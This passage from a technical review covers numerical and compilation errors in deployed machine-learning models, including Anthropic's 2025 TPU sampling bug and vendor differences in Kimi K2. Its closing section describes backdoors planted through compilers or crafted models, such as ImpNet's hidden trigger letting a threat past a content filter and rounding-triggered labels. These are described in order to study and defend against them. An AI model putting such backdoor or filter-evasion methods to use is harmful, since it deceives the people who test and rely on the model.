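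A deployed model that fails may still meet its requirements, because the budget assumes that every prediction moves by the full ε in the most harmful direction, which is very unlikely. A team whose model failed could measure R² directly on the deployed model and might find it above 0.83.

The single-precision results on the T1042 are convincing for these two models, with differences thousands of times smaller than even the corrected limit. The experiment provides much less evidence about quantized models on embedded hardware, because all the integer and 16-bit versions ran on the server. The researchers also compiled the C code without optimization, so they did not test the changes that an optimizing compiler makes.

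In a follow-up, *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2026) ran the weight estimator on older avionics computers. They judged it suitable for critical functions such as on-board alerting.

### What a sampled bound covers

In the original experiment, the researchers measured ε on the same test inputs they had used for the metrics. The budget adds little for those inputs, because the researchers had the correct answers and could have recalculated every metric from the deployed model's outputs. The budget is more useful for inputs whose correct answers are unknown. Engineers do not need those answers to compare two models, so they could run millions of recorded or synthetic inputs, including extreme conditions missing from the labelled data.

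Valot and colleagues recognise that the test set may not be sufficient or appropriate for checking an implementation, although EASA's objective IMP-08 relies on it. They suggest that the model description should state a maximum probability of exceeding ε, but they leave proving the bound to future work.

With 4,288 independent samples from normal operation, a tester could put the probability of an error above the limit below about 1 in 1,400 at 95% confidence, but measurements taken moments apart on the same flight are not independent. A rare large error would barely change an average such as the MAE, but a single one could exceed the limit on the maximum error.

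### Proving the bound

A proof would cover every input in a region, including those that nobody sampled. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, provides one for dense networks with activations such as ReLU. It follows the rounding error through the network one layer at a time:

error after a layer ≤ a × (error before it) + b

Here a is roughly the most the layer can magnify an incoming difference, and b is the rounding error the layer adds, which grows with the layer's width and the size of its numbers. The error starts at 0 because the input is exact. If a is 2 and b is 0.000001 in each of ten layers, the final bound is about 0.001.

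This formula holds for any order of additions, so engineers would not have to fix the order as SL2 requires, but the computer-checked version of the proof assumes one particular order. *Spec2Weights* (2026) gives a 32-bit bound for small networks, including some that calculate taxes. That bound holds for any order, with or without fused multiply-add. A team relying on such a bound could also leave some SL3 choices to the compiler.

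Murray used the bound to certify that no small change to an image could alter a classifier's answer. On handwritten digits, allowing for 32-bit rounding reduced the share of certified test images only from 95.7% to 95.5%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the share fell from 46% to 19%, and additional measurements from a 64-bit run raised it to 33%. The method could not certify any images with 16-bit floating point. Valot and colleagues' measurements at 16 bits were far more encouraging, but they cover only the samples tested.

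Other researchers have tried to verify the code itself. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, assembled a benchmark of networks written in C for general-purpose program verifiers. According to Murray, the networks have at most 170,000 parameters, and the verifiers solve few of the problems. *TorchLean* (2026) uses the proof language Lean to combine rounding bounds for individual operations into an error budget for a whole network, but someone still has to show that the real hardware follows the arithmetic assumed in the proof.

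Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that exploit such a mismatch by detecting the order or precision of operations and behaving differently as a result. These networks misled every verifier the researchers tested.

Bounds on quantization error are much looser. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) compares aircraft collision-avoidance networks with versions quantized to 6, 8 and 10 bits. Each network has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. The guaranteed range for the quantization error was 1.4 wide on average when each input could vary by about 0.01 around a chosen point, and 706 wide when each input could vary by 0.1.

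Most of that width probably comes from the method. It bounds the original and quantized networks separately and then subtracts the bounds, so the allowances for each network add up. With inputs varying by about 0.07, going from 6 to 10 bits changed the range by less than 0.3%, although finer rounding should make the true error smaller. An older method, *QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022), tracks the difference between the networks layer by layer. In the same comparison, its ranges were wider for small variations (8.5) and narrower for large ones (435).

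One way around this is to divide the inputs into many small boxes and prove a bound for each. If each of the five inputs spans a range of 1, this takes about 147 million boxes of the smallest size tested. At the reported 94 milliseconds per box, one laptop would need about five months. The weight estimator has 320 inputs instead of five, so this method would be infeasible.

### From one number to a choice between classes

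The helicopter models suit an error budget because each outputs a single number, and a small change in that number changes the error by no more than the same amount. A classifier instead picks the class with the highest score, so a small change in the scores usually has no effect but can change the chosen class when the top two scores are close.

Valot and colleagues extend their method to classifiers but do not test it on one. If each score can move by up to ε, the answer can change only when the highest score leads the next by 2ε or less. They propose trying several values of ε, counting how many correct answers could be lost at each, and choosing the largest value that still meets the accuracy requirement. Suppose a classifier gets 9,500 of 10,000 images right and needs 9,400, so it can lose 100 correct answers. If 100 correct answers have a lead below 0.05, ε must stay just under 0.025.

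For object detection, they calculate the worst overlap between the predicted and true boxes. Suppose the true box is 100 by 100 pixels and the predicted box is 90 by 90 and shares a corner with it, so they overlap by 81%. If the implementation can move the opposite corner of the predicted box by 5 pixels both horizontally and vertically, the overlap could fall to 72%, which would still count as a detection with a 50% threshold.

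These budgets protect average performance but not individual answers. A team could require decision equivalence, meaning that the two models choose the same class on every test input. The deployed model could then fail the test because of a single near-tie, even if neither answer was clearly better.

A network can also have good accuracy despite large rounding errors. Murray added 1,000,000 to the output of every neuron in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and subtracted the effect in the next layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel. But 32-bit numbers near a million are 1/16 apart, so the rounding errors became about a million times larger. Accuracy barely changed, from 98.40% to 98.33%, and a verifier that assumed exact arithmetic still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of the certified images, a search found an image within the certified distance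 that the network classified differently.

### Why language models have no obvious error budget

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. If rounding changes one token, the checkpoint and the deployed model have different inputs from then on, so a bound on the difference between their scores for the same input no longer applies.

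Even rare changes add up over a long answer. If two versions have a 99.9% chance of agreeing on each token, independently of the other tokens, they have only about a 61% chance of agreeing on an entire 500-token answer.

Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran models with 1 to 12 billion parameters in two 16-bit formats, bfloat16 and FP16, always choosing the highest-scoring token. Between 49% and 100% of prompts produced different outputs, depending on the model and the task. For one small model, they compared 59 diverging prompts with prompts on which the formats agreed. Where the outputs split, the top token's median lead was about 0.00001, and the lead was exactly zero in 30 cases. The median lead was about 5.9 for the prompts on which the formats agreed.

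More precise arithmetic makes outputs agree more often if every version uses it. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan and colleagues (2025) ran a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems under several system configurations. Over 90% of the outputs diverged in bfloat16, compared with 2.2% in 32-bit floating point. But increasing precision in only part of the calculation can reduce agreement. When Du and colleagues recalculated only the final scores in 32 bits at near-ties, the two formats agreed on 63% of prompts. Extending the 32-bit calculation to earlier layers lowered this to 44%.

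An error budget is possible for one narrow measure, how well the model predicts existing text. If both versions process the same text and no score differs by more than ε, the logarithm of each token's probability changes by at most 2ε, and so does its average over the text. This does not limit how often the model's own answers are wrong or harmful. Proving a useful ε for a large model is also difficult. *TAO* (2025), a system for checking neural-network computations across devices, bounds the rounding error of each operation separately because carrying the bounds through a deep network is impractical.

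Outputs with different wording can still give the same result. When Du and colleagues had a 3-billion-parameter model write short programs, the two formats produced identical text for only 26% of the tasks, but for 97.6% of the tasks the two programs either both passed the tests or both failed. On school mathematics problems, however, the same model's final answer changed between right and wrong for 19% of prompts. A team can't derive either figure from the size of the rounding errors, so it has to repeat its evaluations on the deployed model, the work that Valot and colleagues hoped to avoid.

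## Translation errors found in deployed models

In August and early September 2025, three faults in the systems that run Anthropic's Claude models intermittently made the models' answers worse. One involved the compiler, and Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces it in detail. The other two were a routing error that sent some short requests to servers set up for very long ones, and a server misconfiguration that occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

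### The compiler error at Anthropic

Anthropic runs Claude on Nvidia GPUs, Amazon Trainium chips and Google TPUs. The error occurred on TPUs, where the XLA compiler produces the machine code. It affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and possibly some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

The error was in how the serving software chose the next token. The model assigns a probability to every possible token, and the software draws one at random. To avoid nonsense, it draws only from the most probable tokens, taking just enough for their probabilities to add up to a threshold such as 0.99. This requires ranking the tokens, which the software does across many chips because Claude is too large for one. At a temperature of zero, which removes the randomness, the software should always choose the most probable token.

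In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers discovered that the TPU version of Claude occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. They added a workaround but did not find the cause until August 2025. Claude computes its probabilities in bfloat16, but the TPU's vector processor works in 32 bits. An XLA option, `xla_allow_excess_precision`, is on by default and lets the compiler run some operations in 32 bits to save time. As a result, operations that should have agreed on the most probable token ran at different precisions.

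For example, suppose the top token has a probability of 0.4010. Bfloat16 numbers of that size are about 0.002 apart, and the nearest one is 0.4004. If one step finds the highest probability in 32 bits, as 0.4010, and a second step keeps only tokens whose 16-bit probability is at least that high, the second step discards the top token because 0.4004 is less than 0.4010.

XLA was doing what the option allows, so this part was not a compiler bug. But someone reading Anthropic's source code would not have seen the change of precision. The change resembles the hidden side effects that objective 9 of DO-178C covers.

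In late August 2025, the engineers deployed a rewrite of the sampling code that fixed the mismatch. They also removed the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary but had been hiding a compiler bug. The bug affected approximate top-k, an operation the software used to find the most probable tokens. This operation trades accuracy for speed, and its errors should affect only the least probable tokens, where they hardly matter. For certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together), the compiled operation sometimes returned completely wrong results and could omit the most probable token.

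The bug was hard to diagnose because its behaviour changed depending on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The engineers first saw the bug in Haiku 3.5 and withdrew the new code there on 4 September. They withdrew it from Opus 3 on 12 September, after users reported similar problems. They never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4, but withdrew the code there too as a precaution.

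The engineers eventually sent XLA's developers a short program that reproduced the bug on a TPU but gives correct results on a CPU. While investigating, they also found that exact top-k was no longer prohibitively slow. They switched to it, moved some more operations to 32 bits, and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

### Why Anthropic's evaluations missed it

Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations before releasing a change, and tries the change on a small group first. These checks did not detect the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. One badly chosen word in a long solution may not alter the final answer, and many benchmarks score only that answer.

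Anthropic also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. If a fault lowered a model's true score from 80% to 79%, a 500-question benchmark could not distinguish the drop from noise, because its standard error is about 1.8 points. Two independent runs would need about 13,000 questions each for a one-point gap to reach two standard errors.

The three faults also overlapped and caused different symptoms on different platforms, and Anthropic's privacy rules limited which conversations its engineers could read. User reports provided much of the evidence. The company has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken implementations, and says it will run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. When users complained again in spring 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the problems to three changes in Claude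 Code and related products. This time, the company could immediately confirm that the underlying model service was unaffected.

### Kimi K2 on other companies' servers

Anthropic controls every deployment of Claude's weights, or at least the software that runs them. In contrast, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI lets anyone download the weights of its Kimi K2 model, and many companies sell access to their own deployments of it. After users reported that these deployments varied in quality, Moonshot built a test, which it describes in *K2 Vendor Verifier*.

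The test concentrates on tool calls, in which a model asks other software to do something, such as run a search, by writing a request in a fixed format. Moonshot sends the same 4,000 prompts to each deployment and to its own official service, then calculates two figures:

- Trigger similarity measures whether the deployment calls a tool on the same prompts as the official service. It is an F1 score, 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of the deployment's tool calls that the official service also made, and R is the share of the official service's tool calls that the deployment also made.
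- Schema accuracy is the share of the deployment's tool calls that follow the required format.

These are some of the results from 15 November 2025 for the September version of the model:

| Deployment | Tool calls | Trigger similarity | Schema accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot (official) | 1,274 | reference | 100% |
| Fireworks | 1,453 | at least 80% | 100% |
| vLLM | 1,325 | at least 80% | 76% |
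| Together | 1,266 | at least 80% | 72% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 70% | 100% |
| Nebius | 644 | 51% | 84% |

Of the 14 deployments outside Moonshot, 12 reached 80% trigger similarity, the level Moonshot considers acceptable. But in six of those 12, about a quarter of the tool calls were invalid. Groq's deployment made only valid calls, but it often called tools at different times from the official one. For K2 Thinking, a version that reasons at length before it answers, 11 of 13 deployments reached the 80% threshold, and the share of valid tool calls ranged from 83% to 100%.

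Moonshot could not require perfect agreement, because the model chooses its words partly at random. In Moonshot's repeated tests of its own service, the September model averaged only 84% trigger similarity and once fell to 82.7%. Moonshot set the threshold a little lower, at 80%, so a fault that lowered a deployment's score by two or three points would pass. Moonshot also sells the reference service, so it has a commercial interest in the results. However, it has published the test script and half of the prompts, so others can check the results.

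### What was wrong in vLLM

vLLM is a widely used open-source program for running language models. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer describes running Moonshot's test on it and getting 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 from the official service. There were three main causes:

1. vLLM left out the marker that tells the model to begin its reply, so the model often just continued the conversation as plain text. For security reasons, vLLM passed on only those settings that Kimi's formatting function explicitly declared, and the setting for this marker was not among them.
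2. vLLM converted empty messages into a list structure. Kimi's template expected text, so it printed the list's programming notation into the prompt.
3. vLLM's parser expected tool-call labels such as `functions.search:2`. When the model wrote `search:2`, the parser failed and discarded the call.

After Moonshot updated the model's template, the number of valid calls rose to 1,007. Trigger similarity was 83.6%, about the same as when Moonshot's service was compared with itself. Some of the remaining 318 invalid calls were to tools that the prompt had not offered. Moonshot's service prevents these calls by restricting which tokens the model can generate, but vLLM had no such restriction.

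None of these faults involved the weights, quantization or a compiler. Engineers who compared the checkpoint's scores with vLLM's on identical tokens would have found nothing wrong. For a language model, the deployed artifact therefore has to include the software that formats prompts and parses answers.

Moonshot replaced the test with a broader one when it released Kimi K2.6 in April 2026. According to Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, many of the strange benchmark scores that users had reported came from wrong sampling settings, such as the temperature. But further testing also revealed widespread differences between the official service and other deployments. The new version has six parts:

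| Test | Faults it is meant to expose |
|---|---|
| Settings check | Servers that do not enforce the required sampling settings |
| OCRBench (text in images) | A broken image pipeline, in about five minutes |
| MMMU Pro (questions about images) | Errors in preparing images for the model |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | Memory-cache bugs and quantization damage that appear only in long answers |
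| Tool calls | The faults that the original test measures |
| SWE-Bench (software repairs) | Failures over a long series of actions |

Running all of this takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot now also gives hosting companies early access to new models so they can test their systems before customers use them.

### Random testing of deep-learning compilers

Individual incidents do not show how common such errors are. Researchers have looked for them systematically by generating random neural networks, much as Csmith generates random C programs. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *NNSmith*, did this in three steps:

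1. Build a random network one operation at a time, using a solver to choose tensor sizes that fit together.
2. Search for weights and inputs that avoid infinities and undefined results, since these would make a comparison meaningless. With PyTorch's default weights, they appeared in 57% of random networks with 20 operations.
3. Run the network in PyTorch and in compiled form, and compare the outputs.

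One bug was in TVM, an open-source deep-learning compiler. It simplified

(⌊(x mod y) / i⌋ × i) mod z

to (x mod y) mod z, as if dividing by i and multiplying by i always cancelled out. They do not, because the brackets ⌊ ⌋ round down. If x mod y is 7, i is 2 and z is 5, the original gives 6 mod 5 = 1 and the simplified version gives 7 mod 5 = 2.

Later tools generate more targeted tests. *Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* (2025) presents OATest, which builds networks to trigger a chosen optimization. In TVM, 91% of its tests did so, and in ONNX Runtime 75% did, compared with 28% and 22% for an earlier tool with the same aim. *Pattern-Guided Graph Synthesis for Suppressing Known Defects in DL Compiler Fuzzing* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents Reprise, which avoids patterns already known to cause a failure, because random tests keep finding the same bugs.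 With an existing tool, a single defect accounted for 65% to 99% of each compiler's crash reports. Reprise found 25 new bugs, 24 of them within a month.

One of these errors shows how hard it can be to decide what counts as a bug. The probabilities from softmax always add up to 1 over the real numbers, so PyTorch's compiler replaced their sum with 1. In floating-point arithmetic, the sum can fall just below 1. If the model then rounds it down, the original model returns 0 and the compiled version returns 1. PyTorch's developers confirmed this as a bug, but Liu and colleagues had classed a very similar case as a false alarm. The model has no official definition of its meaning that could settle the question, as a language standard might for C.

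Random testing also misses many real bugs. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*, studied 116 confirmed bugs that made `torch.compile`, PyTorch's built-in compiler, give wrong outputs without warning. They ran five testing tools, including NNSmith, on the 77 bugs they could reproduce on ordinary hardware. Together, the tools found 26 bugs, but none of the 15 in the first stage of compilation, which works out what operations a program performs.

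Some of those 15 errors appear only when a compiled model runs more than once. In one example of this kind, a model steps through a stored list and should return 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 on successive runs. The compiled version returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5 because it reused old code after the model's internal counter had changed. Most testing tools would miss this error because they compare only a single run before and after compilation, and the first output is correct.

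Other bugs came from compiler settings. For instance, `torch.compile` had passed GCC an option that permits unsafe changes to arithmetic, so compiled models rounded differently. Li and colleagues used what they learned to write a testing tool, which found 23 more wrong-output bugs. PyTorch's developers confirmed all of them.

### Model converters

Errors can also arise earlier, when developers export a model to another format. *Interoperability in Deep Learning* (Jajal, Kocinare and colleagues, 2023) examined 200 resolved problem reports about the tools that convert PyTorch and TensorFlow models to ONNX. About three-quarters of the failures occurred when the converter replaced individual operations with their ONNX equivalents.

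Across these studies, a substantial minority of bugs produced a wrong result without a crash:

| Study | Bugs or reports counted | Total | Wrong output, no crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | New bugs in three compilers and PyTorch's exporter | 72 | 17 (24%) |
| Feng and colleagues | New bugs in three compilers | 25 | 10 (40%) |
| Li and colleagues | High-priority reports about `torch.compile` in one year | 138 | 57 (41%) |
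| Jajal and colleagues | Resolved reports about two ONNX converters | 200 | 65 (33%) |

These shares probably understate the problem, since a crash is much easier to notice and report than a slightly wrong answer. Programs that serve language models show a similar pattern. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025) found that over 35% of bugs in five such programs had symptoms other than a crash. *Ekka* (2026) examined 70 silent errors in vLLM and its competitor SGLang. The most common symptom, in 44% of cases, was plausible text that scored lower on benchmarks.

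Jajal and colleagues also converted models themselves and compared the outputs. Only 20 of about 2,600 successful conversions of real models gave different results, compared with 320 (26%) of the 1,244 random models that converted and ran. (The paper gives 9% because it includes models that failed to convert or load.) But they counted any difference above 0.0000001 as a mismatch, a tolerance 10,000 times smaller than NNSmith's. Adjacent single-precision numbers between 1 and 2 are slightly further apart than that, so a change in the last digit would count, and some of the mismatches are probably ordinary rounding.

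More recent results for ordinary models are encouraging when the models are not quantized. Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, converted four image classifiers and a text classifier with four common tools. All 34 conversions that kept strict 32-bit precision chose the same answer as PyTorch on every test input. An 8-bit quantized version of one image classifier, ResNet-50, was only 0.15 points less accurate than the original but gave a different answer on 4.07% of images. Even two 8-bit versions made with the same tool disagreed on 3.44% of images, because the tool had set their rounding ranges from different samples of data.

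### Faults that a test run elsewhere can miss

Back-to-back testing finds many of these errors. A comparison exposed vLLM's formatting faults immediately, and NNSmith and its successors also find wrong outputs by comparison. But the method works only if the test runs the same compiled code that handles users' requests.

Testing can miss a fault that depends on batch size. XLA generally compiles a separate program for each set of tensor sizes, so batches of 8 and 40 requests may run different machine code. Suppose a bug affects only batches of 33 to 40. A tester who sends one prompt at a time to an idle server will never trigger it, however many prompts they send. A user will trigger it only when the server is busy enough to form a batch of that size, and may get a correct answer to the same prompt a minute later.

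XLA generates different code for a CPU than for a TPU, so a team that tested Anthropic's sampling code on a CPU would have missed the error. DO-178C's tests on the target computer are meant to catch this kind of error.

Testing an operation by itself can also be misleading. A compiler may merge an operation with its neighbours, and a debugging tool that records intermediate values can prevent the merge, hiding a fault that the merge causes. CAST-12's sample programs have a similar weakness because they test constructs outside the real software.

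Small errors in one part of a model can also have larger effects on the whole. *Understanding the Impact of Tolerance Threshold in Automated GPU Kernel Optimization* (2026) took optimized GPU kernels that had passed a test of their own outputs and put them into complete models. In 55% of 2,739 trials, at least one of the model's final outputs changed. Usually very few outputs changed, but in 4.4% of trials accuracy fell by more than half a percentage point.

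Avionics methods would have helped with both parts of Anthropic's compiler problem. An engineer who listed the operations in the compiled program, as objective 9 suggests, could have noticed 32-bit arithmetic where the source specified 16 bits. The same list would probably not have revealed the top-k bug, because the source did specify a top-k operation. Testing against requirements suits that bug better. The result must always include the most probable token, which engineers can check by fully sorting the same probabilities. They would have to run this check on a TPU, within the complete sampling code, at every batch size the servers use.

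## Backdoors that appear when a model is compiled

The translation errors at Anthropic and in vLLM were accidents. An attacker could cause such errors deliberately, either by tampering with the compiler or by publishing a model that becomes harmful when an unaltered compiler processes it. Tracing compiled operations back to the source, as avionics engineers do, should expose what a corrupted compiler adds, but it would not expose the crafted model, because in that case the compiler adds nothing.

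### ImpNet: a compiler that adds a backdoor

*ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) applies Thompson's malicious-compiler idea to neural networks. The researchers modified the TVM compiler so that it adds a few operations to a model's graph before translating the graph into machine code. These operations check the input for a trigger and, if it is there, replace the model's answer with one the attacker has chosen. According to the researchers' post on Light Blue Touchpaper, the compiler only has to recognise what sort of model it is compiling, such as one for images or one for text.

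The triggers are patterns of repetition that a reader would not notice. In one example, a content filter flags a passage that threatens to blow up buses and trains. A very similar passage gets through because the gaps between its uses of the word "and" match a secret pattern. With seven gaps of up to nine tokens each, there are 9⁷, or about 4.8 million, possible patterns. A search of Wikipedia found no match for the secret one. The image trigger is a 10×10 patch with imperceptibly altered colours and 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns, so no tester could find it by trial and error.

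In tests, the trigger always worked, and accuracy on ordinary inputs did not change. Inspecting the training data, architecture or weights would not reveal the backdoor, because the checkpoint does not contain it. A digital signature shows who issued the compiled file, but an honest developer might sign a file without knowing that the compiler had corrupted it. In metamorphic testing, testers change a model in ways that should not affect its outputs and check that the compiled versions agree. This would also miss the backdoor, because every version would carry it.

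The researchers also disassembled an infected language model. The program's top-level structure was unchanged, but one function now called three extra functions, which added about 600 lines to its 12,000. The names of the extra functions gave clues to their purpose, but an attacker who distributes compiled models could remove those names. The disassembler also could not name 114 other functions in the program. Clifford and colleagues consider it intractable in general to find the backdoor in the machine code without knowing the attack in advance.

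They discuss several defences but fully trust none of them. Running the model twice, once with slight noise added to the input, would expose the existing triggers but double the computation, and a sturdier trigger could survive the noise. Reading the compiler's source code line by line helps only if the attacker put the malicious code there, and few teams review it this closely. Compiling each layer separately makes the attack harder, but a corrupted compiler could pass the trigger from one layer to the next.

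Clifford and colleagues therefore call for provenance (evidence of origin) at every stage from the data to the hardware specification. They urge users of safety-critical models to reject precompiled models and any proprietary compiler they cannot verify. They also want compiler teams to watch their source code more closely, even if that means supporting less hardware.

### Three kinds of equivalence

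Checking a compiler's provenance offers much less protection when the compiler is unmodified. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can exploit the ordinary rounding of such a compiler. The paper won a Distinguished Paper Award at a leading security conference, according to Columbia University's *Security Research Recognized at IEEE S&P 2026*.

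The researchers define three ways in which a compiled model C can match the original model M:

| Type of equivalence | Requirement | Inputs it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | M and C give every class the same score | All possible inputs |
| Decision | M and C choose the same class | All possible inputs |
| Observable decision | M and C choose the same class | A finite sample |

A back-to-back test that compares labels can establish only observable decision equivalence.

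Compilers usually fail to achieve semantic equivalence because they rearrange arithmetic. In one of the paper's examples, a small model computes ((0.1 × x + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1.0, and the compiler merges its two operations into 0.1 × x + 0.2. The two formulas are mathematically equal, but in single precision 0.3 − 0.1 comes out as 0.20000002. If the compiler stores that number, the compiled model returns 0.40000004 for x = 2, while the original returns 0.4.

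Such a difference matters only when two classes are almost tied, as in this example:

| | Score for "cat" | Score for "dog" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.7000005 | 0.7000001 | cat |
| Compiled model | 0.7000002 | 0.7000004 | dog |

Each score has moved by only 0.0000003.

Chen and colleagues first measured how much compiling changes the outputs of ordinary models. They compiled three image classifiers with PyTorch's compiler, TVM and ONNX Runtime, on an Intel processor and an Nvidia GPU, and ran 100 random test images through each version. The scores always changed slightly, but never by more than 0.000001, and all the labels matched. This is fairly weak evidence of decision equivalence, because with no mismatches among 100 images, a tester can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3% of such images would get a different label.

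### A crafted model and an untampered compiler

In the attack, the victim downloads a model from a public site, tests it, finds nothing wrong and compiles it for use. The attacker does not modify the compiler or touch the victim's computers, but has a copy of the same compiler in the main experiments.

The attacker designs the model to magnify a rounding difference between its original and compiled versions. When the trigger is present, this difference activates part of the compiled network, which pushes the output towards the attacker's label. The same part stays inactive in the original model, so the trigger has almost no effect there. Without the trigger, it stays inactive in both versions.

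The researchers tested six image classifiers with the same three compilers and two kinds of hardware, which makes 36 combinations. The trigger was a small patch in the corner of the image. These are the results for a small network that sorts images into ten classes, with PyTorch's compiler on the GPU:

| | Before compilation | After compilation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on ordinary images | 87.65% | 87.65% |
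| Triggered images that get the attacker's label | 10.80% | 100% |

With ten classes, 10.80% is about what guessing would produce. The paper's abstract reports a 100% success rate after compilation, but in its detailed results the rate was at least 99.88% in 32 of the combinations and about 97% in the other four. On ordinary images, the original and compiled versions chose the same label at least 99.91% of the time.

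Four backdoor detectors gave the uncompiled models scores similar to those of clean models, but gave much more suspicious scores to models with a conventional backdoor. This test was reasonable because a careful buyer might run such detectors on a downloaded checkpoint, but it does not show whether they would have found the backdoor in the compiled version.

The attack left one visible sign, a drop in accuracy of up to about three percentage points compared with clean models. A buyer could notice this if the attacker had altered a well-known model with published accuracy figures, but nobody would notice it in a new model with no clean version for comparison.

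The attack also worked with two more compilers and on text classifiers. An attacker who guesses the wrong compiler may still succeed, though success varied widely with the combination of guessed and actual compiler. The researchers could also restrict the backdoor to one configuration. One model gave the attacker's label to 99.79% of triggered images when compiled with PyTorch for a GPU, but only about as often as chance in the other five configurations. A tester who compiled it for a CPU, or used another compiler on the same GPU, would have missed the backdoor.

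### Natural triggers in popular models

In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in models nobody had tampered with. They took the 100 most downloaded models in their selection from Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, and compiled them with PyTorch for a GPU. One of them, Microsoft's ResNet-50, had about 230 million downloads in a month.

The researchers searched each of 100 models for images on which the top two scores were nearly tied and compilation changed the answer. They then replaced the less important pixels with random values, as long as the answer still changed at least 80% of the time, and called the remaining pixels a natural trigger. They found these triggers in 31 of the models.

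The triggers are large. In one example, the researchers could replace 25,373 pixels, about half of a 224×224 image, and had to keep the rest. It is surprising that a near-tie survives that much change, unless the replaced pixels barely affect the two leading scores.

"Adversarial input", the usual term for an input built to mislead a model, seems the right term for this, rather than "backdoor". The method finds an image close to a decision boundary, the point at which the model switches from one class to another, and every classifier has such boundaries. No one planted the behaviour, and the method does not let an attacker stamp a small pattern on any picture to get a chosen label. The reusable set of pixels does somewhat resemble a backdoor's trigger.

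Möller, Pirch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends*, use that term for a closely related finding. They searched for valid images on which an unmodified model gives different answers depending on which math library multiplies its matrices. For a large image classifier, the search succeeded for 27% to 44% of starting images when both libraries ran on CPUs, and for all of them when one ran on an Nvidia GPU. Simpler searches did far worse. One that moved step by step between two images of different classes almost never found a disagreement between two CPU libraries on the smaller models.

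These searches show that such inputs exist, but reveal little about how often users will meet one. Chen and colleagues provide better evidence of that from a test in which they compiled clean models and compared labels on full test sets of 10,000 images. At most 6 labels changed. Some clean models therefore failed even observable decision equivalence once the sample was large enough.

Six changed answers in 10,000 is also more than would be expected from the measured deviations. If the gaps between the top two scores were spread evenly from 0 to 1, deviations large enough to close a gap of 0.000001 would change about one answer in a million. So some deviations were probably larger than those in the sample of 100 images.

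The ordinary risk for a classifier is therefore small but real. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) reports a similar effect in language models, where two programs for running the same model can be equally accurate but answer different questions correctly. An attacker gains little from a natural trigger, since adversarial inputs can fool a classifier without help from a compiler. The main advantage would be avoiding investigation, because the error would disappear if an engineer reran the suspicious input on an uncompiled copy of the model.

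### Follow-up attacks and defences

*Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) got a similar effect from numerical differences between GPUs. For example, the squares of 10,000 numbers that are all 0.01 add up to 1, but an Nvidia A100 returned 0.99999994 and an H100 returned 0.99999905. The researchers altered image classifiers so that one chosen image got different labels on two GPUs. This worked at least 94% of the time for almost every pair they tried. The exception was a ResNet model on an A100 and a virtual share of an A100, because the two produced identical bits.

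Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?*, extended the compiler attack to language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. The attack succeeded about 90% of the time on average with PyTorch's default compiler. It is less certain how well the attack works in another compilation mode, because the paper's text and tables are inconsistent on this point.

The defences that researchers have measured vary greatly in how well they work:

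| Defence | Attack success that remained | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Briefly train the model further on clean data | 5% to 24% for Chen and colleagues' attack; at most 6% for the GPU attack | Needs data and computing time, and changes the model |
| Add noise to the input | GPU attack survives small amounts, then fades quickly | Too much noise could harm accuracy |
| Change the batch size | Anywhere from about 0% to 100% for the GPU attack | Unreliable |
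| Run a 32-bit model partly in lower precision | 10% to 25% for the GPU attack | Unreliable |

Further training is the most effective of these, but Chen and colleagues do not consider it sufficient. The attack's success rate stayed well above a clean model's, and they found 88 to 126 natural triggers in each of the three models they retrained. Further training also creates a new checkpoint, so the team would have to repeat its earlier evaluations.

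Adding noise works better against inputs that an attacker finds by searching. In the 2025 study, Möller and colleagues calculated the noise from the input and a secret key, so an attacker could not predict it but the model still gave the same answer each time it received the same input. The search then failed completely in most cases and succeeded at most 0.69% of the time, and the noise did not harm accuracy. This defence assumes the attacker can choose the input but not the model. Someone who designs the model could try to make its backdoor tolerate noise.

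A team can check for ordinary near-ties, where the top label has only a small lead, and recalculate just those predictions. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) examines text classifiers whose labels depend on how the server processes a request. Rerunning the near-ties in a fixed setup caught all 44 disagreements in a held-out test, but required recalculating 22% of requests. This approach would probably miss a planted backdoor that makes the compiled model confident in the wrong answer.

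### What avionics checks would find

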